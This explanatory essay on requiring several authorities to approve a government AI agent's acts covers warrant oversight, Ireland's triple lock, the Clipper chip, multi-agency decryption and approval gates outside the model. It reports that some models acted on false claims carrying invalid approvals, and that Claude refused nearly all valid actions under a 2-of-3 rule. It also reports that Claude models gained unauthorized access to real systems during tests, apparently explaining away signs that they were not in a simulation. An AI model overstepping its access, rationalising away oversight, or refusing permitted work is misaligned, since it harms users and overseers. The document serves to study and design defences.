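Figures from other countries are just as ambiguous. Canada's intelligence commissioner reviews whether ministers' reasons for authorising certain intelligence activities are reasonable. In 2025, he received 14 authorisations, approved 13 and partly approved the other (The Canadian Press, 2026).

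In the United States, a federal wiretap in a criminal case needs authorisation from a senior Justice Department official and an order from a judge, who must independently find probable cause. Foreign-intelligence surveillance usually needs the attorney general's approval and an order from a special court. That court seldom rejects applications outright, but its presiding judge told senators in 2013 that 24.4% of applications over three months had changed substantively after the court's questions or other action.

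Active questioning by judges did not prevent a serious failure. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four. A judge is much less likely to notice a fact that the applicant left out than a weak argument in the application.

British commissioners face the same difficulty. They can require agencies and departments to provide information, but they have to know what to ask for. During an inspection in November 2023, IPCO learned of documents that the Foreign Office had cited in applications to authorise intelligence activities abroad. The department refused to hand them over. On 3 July 2024 the foreign secretary upheld the refusal, arguing that the documents fell outside the commissioner's remit. The department offered a summary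 of his conclusions instead.

No public authority had refused IPCO a document before. The commissioner sent a formal demand under his legal powers and asked the next foreign secretary, who took office after that month's election, to reconsider. IPCO received the documents in September, about ten months after the inspection. These authorisations do not need a commissioner's approval, so IPCO could not delay them while it waited. Under the double lock, a commissioner who lacks a document can withhold approval.

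An agency may also give false information. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* summarises its findings about an MI5 agent. Someone at MI5 departed from the "neither confirm nor deny" policy when speaking to a BBC journalist and did not report it. MI5 then relied on a false account in the courts and before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. Judges in those proceedings, which did not concern warrant applications, had to rely on the agency's account, as they do when considering warrants.

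The commissioners' budget also comes from the government they check. The Home Secretary, who issues many of the warrants, allocated IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before. In October 2024 the number of commissioners fell from 15 to 13, and each now works 80 days a year instead of 90, which cut their total working days by 23%. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner accepted these changes after an internal review concluded that the authorisation service would not suffer. However, IPCO warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

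The prime minister appoints the commissioners and has reappointed 11 of the original group for another three-year term, as IPCO announced. Senior judges help recommend candidates, and removing a commissioner early normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Commissioners therefore have much more protection than officials whom a minister can dismiss at will, although the need for reappointment leaves some room for pressure.

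### Ireland's triple lock

Ireland requires three approvals to send more than 12 soldiers abroad on an international mission: a government decision, a vote of the Dáil (the lower house of parliament) and a United Nations mandate. The government wants to remove the requirement for a UN mandate.

Its main example is Operation IRINI, a European naval mission against arms smuggling in the Mediterranean. Ireland withdrew in 2026 because the UN Security Council's mandate had lapsed, according to RTÉ's *Legislation to remove Triple Lock expected to be enacted*. The defence minister, Helen McEntee, told the cabinet that leaving had harmed the mission and deprived Irish forces of useful experience.

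When an approval expires, members who oppose a mission can end it just by preventing renewal. A six-month court order freezing the 400 accounts would work the same way. If a vacancy prevented the court from renewing it, both donors and fraudsters would get the money back.

A decision by the 15-member Security Council needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members, so China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States can block a mandate alone. A government source told RTÉ that the triple lock gives other countries "an effective veto" over where Irish peacekeepers go, and that elected Irish representatives should make the decision. The source also said Ireland would stay militarily unaligned.

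Opponents believe the change would undermine Irish neutrality. Catherine Connolly, now Ireland's president, has described the triple lock as "at the core" of that neutrality and said there should be a referendum. In March 2026 about 400 academics and other university workers wrote to the prime minister in protest.

The Oireachtas' *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes the bill as introduced in parliament, or Oireachtas.

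| Size of contingent | Approvals under existing law | Approvals under the bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | Government | Government |
| 13 to 50 | Government, Dáil and UN | Government |
| More than 50 | Government, Dáil and UN | Government and Dáil |

A mission would still have to be for peacekeeping, peace enforcement or conflict prevention, and consistent with the principles of the UN Charter. The government would judge whether a mission met that test, and for larger contingents the Dáil would too. The bill thus replaces an outside approver with a standard that the government and the Dáil apply to their own decisions.

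The loss of the UN mandate matters more because an Irish government, like most parliamentary governments, normally commands a majority in the legislature. The bill passed its second stage by 79 votes to 71 on 21 October 2026 (Burne, 2026, *Dáil votes to abolish the Triple Lock by 79 votes to 71*). Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, did not allow its members a free vote on it. If party discipline held similarly over a deployment, requiring both approvals would provide little more protection than requiring one.

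The best argument for keeping the UN mandate requirement is that, of the three approvals, it is the only one an Irish government cannot obtain through its own majority. The government's best argument against it is that the states that can withhold a mandate do not answer to Irish voters and may withhold it for reasons unrelated to the mission.

Willie O'Dea, a former defence minister from the governing party Fianna Fáil, proposed a compromise in November. It would require approval from the UN General Assembly but not the Security Council, according to Loughlin (2026), in *Foreign affairs minister to consider amendment to triple lock legislation*. The government would have to name a specific resolution allowing the deployment. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, where important decisions on peace and security need two-thirds of the members voting. If all 193 members voted, a resolution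 would need 129 votes, so 65 members could block it, whereas a single permanent member can block one in the Security Council. The Irish government would still need approval from a body it does not control, though winning enough votes could take time.

The Irish Times' *Triple lock Bill won’t change in a way that ‘ties our hands’* (2026) reported that McEntee at first ruled out any change that "ties our hands". On 3 December O'Dea confirmed that he would support the bill, saying that forthcoming amendments had "reassured" him, according to The Irish Times' *O’Dea confirms he will support Government’s plan to overhaul triple lock* (2026). Twelve Fianna Fáil members were then set to back it. The bill had not become law at that point, and the triple lock remained in force.

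### The Clipper chip

Neither the double lock nor the triple lock physically prevents anyone from acting. A phone company that receives a British warrant has the equipment to tap the line whether or not a commissioner has approved the warrant. Encryption can make such a rule harder to break, as the locks on nuclear weapons can, but this depends on who holds the keys.

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while letting the authorities listen when they had legal permission. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, which the government split into two parts by a simple form of secret sharing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to hold one part, and an office of the Treasury Department the other.

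For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key. The chip encrypted that key with its own permanent one and sent it along with the call, together with the chip's serial number. To listen in, investigators would:

1. use a special decoder to read the serial number,
2. certify to both key holders that they had legal authority for the wiretap, and
3. combine the two parts of the chip's key, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

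This was a 2-of-2 rule, and it protected against one dishonest official or a theft from one office. But both departments answered to the president, and the courts, which normally had to authorise a wiretap, held no part of the key. The key holders were to rely on investigators to certify their own legal authority. The chip could not enforce the need for a court order, so a false certification could have obtained both parts of the key.

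The chip could also fail to give authorized investigators access. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the data sent with it passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could generate random data until some of it passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then go through, but investigators could not recover its key even with the consent of both departments. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government had largely given up on the chip by 1996.

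### Warrants that need several agencies to decrypt

Two decades later, the computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum designed protocols for searches in which several agencies must cooperate to decrypt a result. They suggested drawing the agencies from different branches of government, so a court could hold one of the keys.

Their first example was a series of robberies at rural American banks. The FBI collected about 150,000 phone numbers from mobile phone towers near four of the banks and looked for a number that appeared at several of them. The search led to the robbers, but it also gave the FBI the numbers of many thousands of people who had just been nearby.

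The protocol finds the matching numbers without revealing the others:

1. The phone companies encrypt the list from each tower in layers, one for each agency.
2. Each agency in turn removes its layer from every entry, adds a new layer using a secret number of its own, and shuffles the list.
3. Once every agency has done this, a phone number looks the same on every list where it appears, but nobody can read it. The agencies can therefore find the matches.
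4. If the number of matches is small enough for the warrant, each agency removes its new layer from those entries only.

Each new layer raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime. Suppose the prime is 23, a phone number is 5, and three agencies have the secret powers 3, 7 and 9. The first agency turns 5 into 10, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. The second turns 10 into 14, and the third turns 14 into 21. The result would be 21 whatever order the agencies went in, so the same phone number always produces the same result. Recovering the 5 takes all three agencies, each reversing its own step. Real systems use far larger numbers.

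Any agency can stop the search by losing its key or refusing to take part. An agency might refuse, for example, if the warrant allows ten results and there are 5,000 matches.

A second protocol traces a suspect's contacts, then their contacts, and so on, while keeping the identities encrypted. In experiments, a search three steps out from a suspect produced 27,000 encrypted entries in under two minutes. Finding the matches among 150,000 encrypted entries took less than ten minutes. The agencies' deliberations would probably take much longer than these computations.

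Phone companies still hold readable records under these protocols, so a company could bypass every agency's key by secretly handing them over. A match may also belong to someone who had good reason to be near all the banks.

The government AI agent could use a similar protocol to search bank records for accounts that had received money from several known frauds. The agent would learn the names of the 400 matching account holders only after the minister, the court and the committee had each helped to decrypt them, and it would learn nothing about other customers. The protocol could not control the freeze that followed, because a bank doesn't need to decrypt anything to stop a payment.

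## Checking approvals outside the AI model

Encryption can't control the freeze itself, so something has to check the approvals before the AI agent freezes the 400 accounts. Developers can train or instruct the AI model to require approvals, or they can use a separate gate that verifies signatures before any tool runs.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts of an agent fit together. A language model does the planning, but it only produces text. Software called a harness turns that text into actions, feeds the results back to the model, and can include approval checkpoints. An action is usually a tool call, a structured request to run a named function, such as "freeze", with details such as an account number.

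According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), whether a tool call runs currently depends on either the model's training or improvised checks in the surrounding application. There is no standard step for authorizing the call before it runs.

### An instruction or a gate

An instruction never to freeze an account without two approvals resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, because it works only if the model follows it. A separate gate is closer to a lock. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) divides the work into three steps:

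1. The model proposes an action from a fixed list and fills in the details.
2. A program that contains no language model checks the proposal against the rules and allows or denies it.
3. If the answer is yes, another program turns the proposal into a command.

The model never sends commands to the banks itself. The gate only checks whether the proposal meets the rules, so the model's case for the freeze has no effect on it, however persuasive. This holds only if the gate is written correctly and there is no other route to the banks' systems.

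*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) compared several ways to enforce approval for orders above €50,000 in a simulated purchasing system. Checking only afterwards left an average of 26.8 unapproved large orders per run of 1,000 orders, and filtering the agent's text left 19.4. Every design that checked orders before sending them stopped all unapproved large orders, even one that used only an if-then rule. When Besanson made the check miss 10% of violations and fail to operate 5% of the time, an average of 3.7 got through. Besanson chose these error rates, so the simulation doesn't show how often real checks fail in these ways.

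### Messages, authority and execution

Zhu and colleagues tested the difference between a model's request and a gate's decision in October 2026. In their example of a $100 expense claim, one agent might pass on a message that the claim is approved, another might have the power to approve it, and a third might request the money from the payment tool.

The authority cut is the smallest number of signers who can produce a valid approval of a false claim. It assumes that each signer controls a separate key, that nobody can forge a signature, that honest signers don't endorse unsupported claims, and that the gate can't check the facts itself. It measures how many signers an attacker must capture but doesn't estimate the attacker's chance of success.

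The experiments used invented tasks in which an agent could request a protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task had two versions with identical messages, but the claim was true in one and false in the other. The agent had no way to tell which version it had been given, so the tests measured how readily a model acted on a claim.

In one experiment, each model faced 240 false claims with invalid approvals.

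| Model | Requested the protected action | Action went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column is zero for all four models because the gate was designed to reject every invalid approval. The requests are more informative, because they show what would have happened if the system had relied on the model to check approvals. With two of the models, it would have failed more than half the time. The other two almost never requested an action without valid approval, so some models are much more careful than others, but a government would have to test each new version to know how careful it was.

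After each of the 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model an up-to-date record and let it choose again. It took the safe step every time, though by then it had the correct information.

A model can notice an old date in the text, but it can't verify a signature by reading a description of it, so only the gate can detect a cryptographic defect. Zhu and colleagues tried ten kinds of defective approval, and only reusing an out-of-date approval made at least three models much more cautious. GPT-5.4's request rate fell by 73.3 percentage points and Llama's by only 3.3.

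The way a message looked also affected the models. Nemotron requested the action on 50% of false claims when the message had no signature, on none when it displayed the sender's verified identity, and on 83.3% when it carried metadata that gave no authority. Its requests on true claims changed similarly, so these details changed how often it acted rather than how well it recognised false claims.

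Sending identical text by different routes made no large difference in any of 27 comparisons. When intermediate agents could rewrite the message, the route mattered for some models. In one comparison, false claims led to the action 33.3 percentage points less often on the second route for GPT-5.4, but 6.7 points more often for Llama. For the 400 accounts, this is a reason to give every authority the original order rather than an agent's retelling.

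### Captured signers and refused payments

A separate test of Llama covered 80 tasks and three signing rules. False claims never led to the action when the number of captured signers was below the authority cut, and always did when it reached the cut. The gate worked correctly in both cases, since the captured signers' approvals were valid.

In another experiment, Claude had the opposite problem, acting on only 0.8% of true claims under a 2-of-3 rule. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a possible drawback of the rule. If an agent likewise failed to attempt a proper freeze, the fraudster would keep the money, because the gate can only allow or block actions that the agent attempts.

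The study's tasks were artificial, so the percentages don't show how often these failures happen in working systems. Each experiment tested one part of the process, and an attempt to test all the parts together produced no usable results. The captured-signer test covers only Llama because Claude and Nemotron failed preliminary checks, and those checks excluded some valid but cautious answers. Llama scored perfectly when too few signers were captured, but it scored 54.2% in the other experiment, so the perfect score doesn't mean that it generally recognises bad approvals.

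### What an approval must specify

A gate that only counts signatures could accept a genuine approval for the wrong act. Zhu and colleagues therefore require each approval to identify the act, its object, its scope and its version, and to be recent. Order 17, the freeze of the 400 accounts, might contain these details:

| Detail | In order 17 | What the gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Freeze the accounts | Closing them or seizing the money |
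| Object | 400 listed account numbers | Any other account |
| Scope | Outgoing payments, for six months | A wider or longer freeze |
| Version | The third draft | An earlier draft with names the court removed |
| Expiry | Once, before Friday at 6 p.m. | Late or repeated use |

In *Provable Compliance* (2026), Blackburn, Hines and colleagues describe a way to enforce such limits on payments. They work for ChainIT, which sells such systems. Their design computes a digest of the payment, a short code that changes if any material detail changes. It then issues a short-lived credential that works once, for that exact payment.

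The same method would protect the list of accounts. Each authority signs the digest of the order it has read, and the gate computes a new digest from the order the agent submits. If the authorities approved 400 accounts and the agent submits those plus one more, the digests don't match, and the gate refuses the whole order until the authorities approve the longer list.

A shorter list is a harder case. The design in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) lets later steps narrow an approved action but never widen it. If new evidence cleared ten people, an agent could freeze the other 390 accounts without new approvals. But leaving out the ten could be an abuse if they were friends of the minister. The gate should therefore report any omitted accounts to all the authorities, or require new approvals for a shorter list too.

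Expiry matters because the facts can change after an authority signs. A prototype by He and Yu, which controls changes to cloud computing systems, typically allows five minutes to carry out a destructive action and two in an emergency. The time starts after approval, so the limit doesn't rush reviewers. The system also repeats some checks immediately before acting, such as whether a server is still out of use. A gate for account-freezing orders could similarly confirm that each account still belongs to the person named.

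Some systems also limit the agent's tools. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a scheme that turns a trusted request into a short-lived certificate and restricts the agent's tools to match. An agent may also pass work to other agents, perhaps one for each bank. Under Besanson's design, each receives only the authority that everyone before it in the chain also has, so delegation never adds to an agent's powers.

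### Rules for combining authorities

Besanson proposes that an action require approval from every relevant authority unless the designer has declared otherwise. If any one of several approvers is enough, the specification must name who qualifies. Cases the specification doesn't cover go to a person. The language model may not settle a conflict between authorities by negotiation, because nobody could audit the result.

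If the system requires every approver by default, forgetting to set a threshold can't let an action through with too few approvals. A designer who wants 2-of-3 approval has to choose it deliberately.

The gate in He and Yu's design combines a threshold with vetoes. It rejects an action if a veto holder refuses or if refusals reach a set number. Otherwise, it approves the action if there are enough approvals and escalates it if there aren't. For example, a freeze might need two approvals, and either two refusals or a veto from the court would reject it.

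| Minister | Court | Committee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Refuses | Approved |
| Approves | Refuses | Approves | Rejected |
| Approves | No answer | Approves | Approved |
| Approves | No answer | Refuses | Escalated |

The third row shows that a veto is weaker than a requirement to approve. If the court is silent, the minister and the committee can freeze the accounts without it. The design by He and Yu also lets the rules require approval from a particular class of reviewer, and a law meant to require the court's consent should use that option.

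The prototype has seven reviewers of five kinds, including programs that check policy, dependencies and risk, and one that refers cases to a person. Low-risk changes need three approvals from at least two kinds of reviewer, and high-risk changes need four from at least three. The variety helps because different reviewers may catch different mistakes. But the design assumes that nobody has compromised the approval system.

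Other proposals use a simple threshold. A sample configuration in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) requires two of three signers, limits each transaction to $10,000 and allows $50,000 a day. One of the three signers is a "human backup", but the other two can approve a transaction without that signer.

Escalation helps only if it leads to someone who can decide in time. If disputed freezes went to the minister alone, the 2-of-3 rule would become 1-of-1 for those cases. Besanson adds that waiting times rise sharply as reviewers approach full capacity, and an answer is useless once the action is irreversible. He and Yu allow a faster emergency procedure with different approval requirements, but it must still produce a record, grant only a narrow permission and be reviewed later.

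Too many requests can also wear reviewers down until they click "approve" by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". It recommends blocking some actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person, depending on how much harm they could do and whether it could be undone. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) similarly reserves human approval for actions that the designer has marked as high-impact, such as payments and deletions. A government agent might look up a branch address without approval but need the full set of approvals for a freeze.

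### Changes to the model and the gate

Changes to the gate, like changes to the list of approvers, need at least as many approvals as the freeze itself. Otherwise one ministry official could lower the threshold or replace the gate's software and then force a freeze alone.

The same rule should cover the model and its standing instructions, even though neither can open the gate. The model may choose the 400 names and write the summary that the authorities read. An official who could change the model or its instructions without anyone else's agreement could make it single out certain suspects or omit evidence in their defence, and the authorities might then approve a bad order without realising it. Each approval could name the version of the model and instructions used to prepare the order, so that the gate would reject orders prepared with any other version.

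Requiring a court to approve every software repair would be slow, and a security flaw may need attention within hours. One solution is to let any single authority pause the agent but require the full set of approvals to restart it with new software. Any authority could then block proper freezes for a while by pausing the agent, so the law would also need a deadline for deciding whether to restart it.

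AI companies face a similar problem with model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed two-party authorization among its protections for weights in a May 2025 report. According to its February 2026 risk report, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources. Anthropic did not design its protections to stop sophisticated insiders, including anyone with lasting access to the systems that process weights.

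Both employees also work for the same company, so the rule offers little protection against an order from its leadership. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends stronger controls across the industry once AI can automate research in key fields. These would restrict even a company's chief executive and address unauthorized changes to models. Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) classed deliberate, malicious and unauthorized changes to weights as critical safety incidents, alongside theft.

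In 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The paper also describes automated reviews of changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

A company's internal approval rules don't bind the outsiders who run its computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that a company's model weights are no more secure than its computing providers. A government that rented computers for its agent would have the same weakness, so its rules on changing the model would have to cover the provider's staff too.

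### The model's own judgment

A gate can't detect that a properly signed order is unlawful. He and Yu accept that their system establishes only that an action followed the required procedure, not that the policy is correct. *AgentTrust* (2026) argues that fixed rules, though fast, light on resources and easy to audit, have a structural limitation that writing more rules can't overcome.

A model that reads the evidence might find that all 400 people had donated to the same party and that nothing connected them to a fraud. It could then decline to submit the order and explain why, as a conscientious official might. This protection matters most when several approvers make the same mistake or take orders from the same person.

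But a model can judge only from what it sees, and someone may have given it false evidence too. Claude also refused to act on nearly all the true claims under the 2-of-3 rule, so caution can block proper acts. If the model's refusal were final, whoever controlled its training would have a veto over the government. A safer arrangement would let the model hold back an order and send its objection to all three authorities, but not approve a freeze. The authorities could then reconsider the order and, if they still agreed, carry it out by other means.

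A government may also use a different version of a model than the public does. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes Claude Gov, a group of models trained for national security work. They were trained, for example, to refuse fewer requests that might be relevant to that work. Anthropic did not monitor their use at the time. Fewer refusals may help officials with legitimate work that a general-purpose model would wrongly decline, but a legislature can't assume that a government's model will refuse as readily as the public version.

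Both kinds of check can fail in the same incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said that an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access, and that the company had largely relied on that environment as its only layer of defence. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and a preliminary investigation suggests they may have explained away evidence that they were not. Anthropic has since added a monitor to its own tests. It blocks suspected escape attempts before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

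## The argument for requiring concurrence before a government AI agent acts

A gate can enforce whatever approval rule a legislature writes, but that doesn't settle whether the rule should demand more than one authority. The argument that it should has five premises:

1. Officials who can refuse unlawful orders are a check on the people who give them, and AI agents remove that check.
2. One captured authority can issue an order that is valid in form.
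3. Several authorities are harder to capture than one.
4. The requirement is enforceable, even against the government it restrains.
5. For some acts, a wrongful block costs less than a wrongful act.

If all five hold for some kind of act, a government AI agent should need the agreement of several authorities before performing it.

### Officials who can refuse

O'Keefe argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because their values differ from his, they have their own duty to obey the law, and they lack many of his legal protections. A developer could build an AI system that obeys every order and has no career to protect or prison sentence to fear.

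Suppose freezing the 400 accounts used to take 20 officials, and each had a 5% chance of refusing or leaking an unlawful order. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would refuse or leak it was 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only one official is needed to run the agent, the chance falls to 5%.

Real officials probably offer less protection than this. They share an employer, usually presume that orders are lawful, and may lose their jobs for refusing. That risk may be growing in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has let Donald Trump dismiss members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from civil servants who have been fired. If officials are losing the freedom to refuse, a check that doesn't depend on them becomes more valuable.

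Another answer is to build agents that refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe has argued for such "law-following" systems, but he points out that the law always has gaps that a clever system could exploit.

How much protection disappears depends on how the government uses the agent. If 20 officials still read every order it prepares, most of the human check remains.

### Orders that look valid

A minister can follow every required step while listing opposition donors as fraud suspects. O'Keefe describes a subtler danger, that a malicious government could use an AI system to target opponents and ignore allies. The system could combine purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications, find thousands of genuine crimes, and recommend whom to prosecute, and each case might be sound on its own.

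Courts can hear complaints afterwards, but O'Keefe notes that defendants rarely succeed in arguing that a prosecution was selective. Approval beforehand can also miss selective prosecution, because a judge who sees only the 400 names cannot tell that the agent left out 300 government supporters with similar evidence against them. To catch this, the application would also have to list the others who met the criteria and the agent's reasons for omitting them.

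Defenders of a strong executive object to requiring permission at all. They argue that voters choose a government to carry out the laws, and that people the voters didn't choose shouldn't be able to stop it. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court notes that most early American states had governors who could act only with a council's consent. The framers of the Constitution rejected that model as too weak. Alexander Hamilton warned that dividing executive power reduces its "activity, secrecy, and dispatch".

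The same framers required the Senate's consent for treaties and senior appointments, and the Fourth Amendment sets conditions for issuing search warrants. An election gives the winner a mandate to set policy on fraud, but it is much less clear that an election lets the winner decide alone that a particular person has committed fraud. The objection is therefore stronger against requiring outside approval for policies than for orders that name individuals.

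*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump's June directive on AI in national security, stresses an unbroken chain of command and defines that chain as a means to "a lawful objective". The Council on Foreign Relations observes that nobody has settled whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful.

### Capturing several authorities

Three authorities are harder to capture than one only if they don't share a weakness, such as one party controlling both the government and the legislature. In time, that party can appoint most of the judges too. A new government controls its ministers from the first day, but it has to wait for judges with long or lifetime terms to leave. Requiring concurrence therefore protects better against sudden abuse than against a party that keeps winning elections.

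### Enforcing the rule against the government

O'Keefe would impose civil and criminal penalties on officials who wilfully use AI without the required approval, and on vendors who wilfully help them. He bases this on the Antideficiency Act, which bars federal employees from spending more than Congress has provided.

Nobody has ever received a criminal penalty under that law, although wilful violators face up to two years in prison, according to Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025). During the 2025 government shutdown, the Trump administration paid the troops with money from research, procurement and housing accounts. It said this was legal, but Democratic-leaning lawyers called it an unprecedented violation. Only the executive could prosecute, and David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, predicted in Axios' *Trump shutdown workarounds test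 a 150-year-old law* (2025) that nobody would face charges, however blatant the violations.

A new administration won't necessarily prosecute violations committed under the previous one. Auditors found violations during the 2018–19 shutdown, and Super knows of no attempt by the Biden administration to prosecute them. Congress usually can't sue over such violations. Its main alternative is to withhold money, which fails if an administration spends without permission.

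A better rule would rely on banks and their customers instead of prosecutors. Banks hold the 400 accounts, so the law could void any freezing order that lacks the court's signature and require a bank that obeys one to pay compensation. Each customer would have suffered the injury that federal courts require before they hear a case. The law should also give customers an express right to sue, because Super identifies the lack of a clear one as a major obstacle under the Antideficiency Act. Court orders can work quickly. When unions challenged plans to dismiss thousands of federal workers during the 2025 shutdown, a judge temporarily blocked the plans and the White House put them on hold.

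Enforcement is harder when the government owns everything involved, such as a military drone or an intelligence database. The gate then needs an operator outside the executive. An AI company could technically operate it, but the White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can disable national security AI or prevent its use. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The restriction on disabling or blocking AI covers companies and adversaries, so it doesn't expressly rule out a gate controlled by a court. Even with such a gate, a determined government could build a second system without one.

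### Which mistake costs more

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposed freezes are wrongful. Suppose also that each approver passes 90% of proper freezes and 10% of wrongful ones, like the hypothetical approvers in the earlier comparison of committees.

| Who must approve | Wrongful freezes carried out | Proper freezes blocked | Extra proper freezes blocked for each wrongful one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
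| Minister | 10 | 90 | – |
| Minister and court | 1 | 171 | 9 |
| Minister, court and committee | 0.1 | 244 | 81 |

Adding the court's veto is worthwhile if a wrongful freeze does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a proper one. Adding the committee's veto as well requires a ratio of more than 81. A ratio high enough to justify a second approval may therefore be too low to justify a third.

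The ratio varies even among freezes. In an ordinary fraud case, blocking the freeze could easily be the worse error, because stolen money is harder to recover than a mistaken freeze is to lift. When the targets are opposition donors just before an election, a wrongful freeze is worse. The length of the freeze also matters, since a six-month freeze can ruin a business that would survive a three-day one.

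Waiting can do even more harm in an emergency. A fraudster can empty an account in minutes, long before three authorities have read the evidence. The usual answer is to exempt urgent cases, but a loosely worded exception can replace the rule. USAFacts' *Antideficiency Act definition* lists exceptions for protecting life or property, for emergencies, and for carrying out the president's constitutional authority. If the law on freezes copied that last exception, a president could claim that it covered almost any order.

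Limiting what the emergency power can do is safer than relying on a definition of "emergency". If one minister and one judge can impose only a three-day hold, they gain no more than that by falsely claiming an emergency.

### O'Keefe's "Protected Use Cases"

O'Keefe would require concurrence for deploying an AI system, not for each act it performs. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and ban AI from them by default. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would submit a detailed proposal describing the system, its safeguards, its test results, who could operate it and for what purposes. Congress could then approve that deployment by ordinary law, and the ban would still cover all others.

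The structure resembles the Posse Comitatus Act, which bans using the regular military for domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it.

One of his reasons is the loss of the human check. Another is that the Senate already approves the heads of departments, and an AI system that did most of a department's work would matter at least as much as its head. He also thinks Congress cannot write good general rules in advance for every design choice. Judging one finished system is easier, and members could consider qualities, such as its "character", that are hard to define in a statute.

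He proposes two exceptions. Congress would approve some classes of AI in advance, such as "narrow" systems that are unlikely to replace large numbers of civil servants. It would also allow development and testing, since the executive can't submit a well-specified system without building one first. Testing would have to be tightly defined, or an agency could use a system on real suspects nationwide and call it a test.

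Each approval could expire on a set date, require reports, and become void if the executive broke its conditions. Congress could let agencies fix security flaws without asking permission again, but forbid them to adapt the system to riskier uses.

O'Keefe considers gridlock perhaps the most compelling objection. A polarised Congress with little technical expertise might reject good systems or never vote on them. He answers that early Congresses controlled spending down to soldiers' daily rations, and that today's Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases. He would also create a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs, so that each party would have experts it trusts. He admits that these resources are unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber".

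His answer shows that Congress could do the work, but not that it would. The default ban provides a better answer. If Congress fails to approve a system, human officials continue to do the job, so the government loses speed and savings but can still investigate crimes. This works only while those officials are still employed. If a government dismissed its fraud investigators before seeking approval, nobody would be there to investigate fraud during a delay, and Congress would be under pressure to approve whatever it received.

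Gridlock could also keep the ban from being enacted. A president who wanted unrestricted use of AI could veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

### Deployments, classes of acts and single acts

A vote to approve an AI system does not determine whom the system will later be ordered to act against. A legislature can approve an agent in January, and a minister can use it against opposition donors in June.

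| What the approval covers | Example | Most suitable authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment | This agent may prepare freezing orders for two years | Legislature | No control over individual targets |
| A class of acts | Freezes of up to six months on evidence of fraud | Legislature, with the executive filling in details | Broad wording can cover abusive orders |
| A single act | Order 17, against 400 listed accounts | Court | Cannot handle very large numbers |

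Legislatures are well suited to approving deployments because deployments are few, a delay of months is tolerable, and the decision involves public values more than evidence about one person. Courts are well suited to approving single acts because judges routinely apply a legal test to facts about named people. The executive should start the process because it can act within hours and has the investigators.

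Courts can review only a limited number of orders. Britain's 13 judicial commissioners, each working 80 days a year, would each have to decide about seven applications a day to handle the 7,200 they received in 2024. At that rate, reviewing a million separate orders a year from an AI agent would take about 650 judges working 220 days each. One order can cover many accounts, as order 17 does, but a judge who receives a list of 100,000 names can't examine the evidence on each.

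For frequent acts with small consequences, such as sending reminder letters, it should be enough to approve the class of acts rather than each one. If an agency wants to perform a harmful act so often that no court could review each instance, the law can cap the number of orders. The cap would block some proper acts, but it would limit how much damage one captured authority could do.

### What the US Constitution allows

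In the United States, the legislature cannot approve single acts in the way the running example assumes. The leading case concerns Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation, using a power Congress had given the attorney general. The law let either house overturn such decisions. In December 1975 the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five others, after a committee had reviewed 340 cases. There was no debate or recorded vote, and members had no printed copy of the resolution.

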